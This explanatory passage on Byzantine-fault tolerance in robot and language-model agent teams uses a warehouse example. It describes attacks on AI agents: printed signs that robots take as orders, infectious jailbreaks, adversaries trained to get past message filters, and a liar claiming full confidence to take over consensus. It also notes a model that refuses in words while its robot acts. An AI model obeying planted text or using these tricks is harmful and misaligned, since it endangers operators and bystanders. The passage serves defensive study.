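The survey by Liu and colleagues describes how an attacker can exploit this by putting written text where a robot's camera will see it. The robot reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as an order. In the warehouse, someone could tape up a notice at the end of aisle 3 telling all robots to leave their parcels there, and every robot that drives past might obey. The intruder wouldn't have reprogrammed any of them, their signatures would still be valid, and they would all agree with one another.

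Suppose each robot's planner fails on 5% of nights. If the failures are independent, more than three of the ten robots fail together on about one night in 1,000. With three more robots, the team can tolerate a fourth failure, and more than four fail together on only about one night in 3,500. But if every failure comes from the shared network, the whole team fails on 5% of nights, however many robots it has. The 3f + 1 rule is still true, but it doesn't help when all ten robots fail at once.

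Faults can also spread from robot to robot. A jailbreak is a message that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules, and an infectious jailbreak also gets the model to pass the message on. If each compromised robot converts one more in every round of messages, a team that starts with one compromised robot has four after two rounds, which is more than a team of ten can tolerate.

The operator can limit shared failures by running different models on different robots. Suppose four models run on three, three, two and two robots. If any one model fails, at most three robots fail with it, which the team can tolerate. Three models wouldn't be enough, because one of them would have to run on at least four robots. Even with four models, though, the failure of one that runs on three robots would use up the team's whole margin and leave none for the two suspects.

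Models with different names may also share parts. Many robots and language models that handle images rely on the same few image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers the rest of the system can use. Li and colleagues note in their survey that weaknesses in these encoders carry over to every system built on them. The operator should therefore check which encoder each model uses before counting two models as separate. A hard limit on motor speed doesn't use the shared weights, so it still works when every planner is wrong.

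### Practising with a hostile teammate

Blumenkamp and Prorok retrained their team to resist only one kind of deceptive robot. A deployed team may not know which member is hostile, or whether a member's odd behaviour is only a fault. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained simulated agents to cope with this uncertainty.

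In each training episode, one agent can be the adversary. A separate network controls its actions and learns to do as much harm as possible, while the other agents learn to finish the task without being told who the adversary is. Some earlier methods also trained agents against hostile teammates, but those agents treated every teammate as a possible adversary throughout, which can make them so cautious that they cooperate badly with honest ones.

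The new method lets each agent change its mind as it watches the others. If θ says which agent is the adversary and H is what an agent has seen and done so far, it chooses its actions to maximise

Σ p(θ | H) × (the lowest reward the adversary could force if θ is true),

where the sum runs over all possible values of θ. The earlier methods in effect used p(θ), the suspicion an agent starts with, and never updated it.

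For example, suppose robot 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that robot 4 is compromised. An honest robot stops in the middle of an aisle on 1% of its trips and a compromised one on 30%. If robot 4 stops once, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

After a second stop, the probability of hostility is 99%, and robot 1 can plan as if robot 4 were hostile while still cooperating with the rest. A real agent can't calculate such probabilities exactly because the adversary's behavior is unknown. Li and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate them, which is possible because the adversary's identity is available during training.

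The researchers tested the method on three simulated games: a very simple game about matching or differing choices, a game in which four players collected food on a 12-by-12 grid, and a battle from the video game StarCraft II in which four soldiers fought three. They made each player the adversary in turn and repeated every test with five random seeds. Against an adversary that had learned to do as much harm as it could, the method earned close to the maximum reward in all three games, about as much as agents that were told who the adversary was. They also tested the method against random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. On average across these threats, it beat the earlier methods by 5.81% in the simple game, 5.88% in the food game and 25.45% in StarCraft II.

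In one battle using an earlier method, the adversary walked away and two teammates followed it, which left a single soldier facing three enemies. With the new method, two badly damaged soldiers retreated while a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and the team concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time.

These results are encouraging, but all of them come from games. The StarCraft team also outnumbered its opponents, so even without the adversary it was three against three. Li and colleagues tested only one adversary at a time and describe handling several as a straightforward extension. Allowing for two adversaries would make the warehouse problem much bigger, because they could be any of 45 pairs of robots.

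This approach is also slower to suspect an attacker that behaves well at first. If robot 4 first made 20 trips without stopping, robot 1 would need to see three stops, instead of one, before its suspicion returned to about 75%. The proof that this approach does at least as well as constant suspicion applies only in the long run, once the agents have had time to identify the adversary. It also assumes that an agent doesn't change sides during an episode.

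### Filtering messages that don't fit together

A robot can also judge its teammates by their messages. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter for robots whose messages are lists of numbers that a network has learned to produce. People can't interpret these messages directly, but robots close together see much of the same scene, so their messages should be related. The filter uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns how closely messages should match given the distance between robots.

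Each robot compares three explanations for a neighbour's message. The neighbour may be telling the truth, it may be describing a believable scene that isn't the one around it, or it may be sending something no real scene would produce. The filter works out the probability c that the neighbour is truthful and multiplies the neighbour's contribution by it:

combined information = own information + Σ c_j × (information from neighbour j).

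The full version also adjusts for the number of neighbours. The robot uses the message as usual when c is close to 1 and ignores it when c is close to 0.

In the first experiment, six simulated drones each saw a small part of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives their accuracy when one drone was lying or faulty.

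| Bad drone | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no aim | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Lies without expecting a filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Keeps its lies within the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained to get past this filter | – | 63.5% |

With a single lying robot, the unfiltered team did little better than a coin toss. The filter undid nearly all the damage unless the liar had trained against it. An attacker who steals a delivery robot can probably copy its filter and train against it, so the operator should expect results closer to the last row.

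The designer must set the largest number of liars the filter considers, just as trimming requires a value for F. With eight drones and two liars, accuracy was 74.8% at a setting of two but only 57.8% at a setting of one. Setting the number too high did much less harm. With one liar, a setting of three gave 75.1% instead of 76.8%. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a higher number, which does less harm here than when robots trim numbers.

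The second experiment used the coverage task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's study of deception, with six robots on a 24-by-24 grid. The researchers measured how much of the free space the team had visited after 58 steps, enough time for six perfectly coordinated robots to visit all of it. The cooperative team covered about 71%. When one selfish robot sent misleading messages, coverage fell to 44.5%, almost exactly what robots achieved by wandering at random. The filter raised coverage to 64.9%, or to 56.5% if the selfish robot had trained against the filter.

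Mitchell and colleagues also tried taking the median of the messages instead, which reduced coverage to 50.9% even when every robot was honest. The median discards unusual messages, and in this task an unusual message may be the most useful one because it comes from a robot that sees something the others can't.

The filter depends on overlap between the robots' views. Each robot in the coverage task could see a 16-by-16 area, a large part of the grid. Delivery robots in separate aisles have almost no overlap in their views, so robot 4 could probably report a nonexistent pallet in aisle 6 without contradicting any other robot. The honest robots also all use the same encoder. If a misleading sign causes the same error in two neighbouring robots, their false messages will support each other, and the filter may well accept both.

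### Six malicious agents out of seven

Unlike these filters, language models can read a message and judge whether its argument makes sense. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that this lets a team of seven agents tolerate six malicious ones, compared with only two under the classical bound.

The "malicious" agents, however, were just weaker language models. In the first tests, GPT-4o-mini played the honest agent and GPT-3.5-turbo played the malicious ones. The researchers picked ten school maths questions and ten safety questions because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one didn't. The agents answered the questions, then compared answers over several rounds.

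On the maths questions, when all seven agents could message one another, 62.86% of the individual answers were right before the agents exchanged any messages. Only one agent was honest, so at most 14.29% of the answers could have been right if the other six had always answered wrongly. On average, then, more than half of the "malicious" agents must have answered correctly. After discussion, 81.43% of the individual answers were right, and the team's overall answer was right on nine questions out of ten.

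The safety questions were harder. The team answered eight out of ten correctly in the fully connected network, but two out of ten when the agents were arranged in a chain and each received messages only from its neighbours.

Zheng and colleagues then added a confidence score, in a method they call CP-WBFT. In one version, each agent states how sure it is, from 0 to 1. In the other, a small program trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimates the agent's confidence from the activity inside its network. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the team picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

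The most striking result came from the version that examined the models' internals. It used two versions of Llama, and this time all six weak agents started with wrong answers. In the fully connected network, all seven agents ended with the right answer. This shows that confidence can help a team find its best member, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker, who could make a compromised robot report any level of confidence.

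### When the liar claims to be certain

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Most of their teams had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. The adversary sent wrong answers from a weak model and always reported a confidence of 1.0. Because agents using CP-WBFT follow their most confident neighbour, this one adversary could mislead all the honest agents.

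They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores what agents say about their own confidence. It adapts the trimming rule for numbers to written answers:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives.
3. Of the answers it scores below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
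4. It reads the remaining answers and revises its own if one of them seems better.

The agents repeat the last three steps for six rounds. The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after the exchange, in teams where all the agents could hear one another.

| Questions | Strong model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
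| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| MATH-500 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| AIME 2025 maths contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 maths contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

The last test had three adversaries and no weaker honest agents. GPT-5.6-sol is far stronger than the models in the 2025 study, but this didn't protect it, because the rule made it adopt the answer with the highest confidence.

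SAC resists this attack much better. But in four of the five tests, the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. The weaker agents gained more from SAC. On MATH-500, for example, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. A team whose members are all equally good may have little reason to discuss such questions.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the agents' network is well enough connected and at most F of an agent's neighbours are unreliable, a reliable agent's filtering keeps only answers that the agent scores at least as highly as the worst answer from a reliable agent. This is like the guarantee for trimmed numbers, except that a language model judges the score. An attacker could write a wrong answer that convinces the model, and if all the honest agents run the same model, the answer may convince all of them. The experiments didn't include such an attack, and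 used only one kind of adversary, in teams of seven or nine. The main comparison was with only one earlier method, so it doesn't show that every other defence would fail.

SAC needs 13 language model calls per agent to run six rounds, or 130 for a team of ten. Even if each call took only a second and the robots worked in parallel, a decision would take 13 seconds, which is too slow for two robots approaching a crossing.

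### Why the classical bound still holds

The 2025 result and the 3f + 1 rule apply to different problems. The 2025 result is about maths problems, which have a correct answer that an agent can work out by itself, so one good agent can reject six bad answers without trusting anyone. The 3f + 1 rule applies when robots must agree on a choice, such as the north or south dock, and either dock will do as long as they all pick the same one.

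In the earlier example with three robots, replacing the robots' software with a language model, however intelligent, wouldn't help B tell whether A or C was lying, because B receives the same messages either way.

The bound is also a worst-case result. With too many Byzantine members, no method can withstand everything they might do, but a method can still succeed against some faults, such as a weaker model's unintentional mistakes. With six malicious agents out of seven, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree with.

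Language-model teams do much worse on tests of agreement itself. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents to settle on a number, with no preference about which. Larger groups agreed less often even when every agent was honest, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Warning the agents that some members might be Byzantine also made honest groups less likely to finish. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model teams can fail to agree even with well over the 3f + 1 members that classical algorithms need to tolerate f Byzantine members.

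So it is probably safest to let language models make proposals but not run the vote. A robot's model could suggest closing aisle 6, and an ordinary program would turn the suggestion into a signed message with a fixed format, such as an aisle number and "open" or "blocked". Another such program would count the votes. Robot 4 could still lie about the aisle, but it couldn't talk the others out of following the voting rules. The robots could keep the free text for human operators and never act on it themselves.

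### What text tests leave out

All the language-model results above come from text tasks, so the methods may not carry over well to robots. SAC works because any agent can check a maths answer by reasoning through it, but Robot 1, in aisle 2, can't determine by reasoning alone whether aisle 6 is blocked.

The survey by Liu and colleagues, which covers work up to 15 August 2026, also warns that a model may refuse a dangerous request in words while the robot carries it out anyway, and that small errors build up because each movement changes what the robot sees next. It lists Byzantine behaviour in multi-robot teams among the open challenges and recommends that designers assume by default that such teams may contain Byzantine members.

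One of the closest tests from 2026 dealt with honest mistakes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, developed a system in which a manager keeps a shared record of who is doing what and which steps must come first. It steps in when an agent's goal or plan drifts too far from its assignment, or when agents report conflicting facts. For plans, it measures the drift as

(steps that differ + prerequisites that differ) / (all steps + all prerequisites).

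In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks for a cup to put away before another agent has confirmed that the cup is clean, so the manager makes the first agent wait. On simulated household tasks, the system scored almost 30 percentage points higher than the same team without added memory, but an older memory method had already gained 26 points.

The same checks might catch some lies. For example, the manager will notice if robot 4 says aisle 6 is blocked and robot 5 says it is clear. But comparing plans relies on each agent describing its own plan truthfully. The evaluation measured teams' cooperation and computing use, not how they coped with a hostile member, so it isn't evidence of Byzantine tolerance.

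An operator who wants to use language models in the warehouse must therefore test the actual team. In simulation, the operator could have a model write one robot's messages, with instructions to delay deliveries and persuade the others to help. The operator could compare the results with those of a team in which the same robot stays silent, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did. To test for shared faults, the operator could tape a false order to a shelf and count how many of the ten robots obey it, with the motors limited to walking pace and nobody on the floor.
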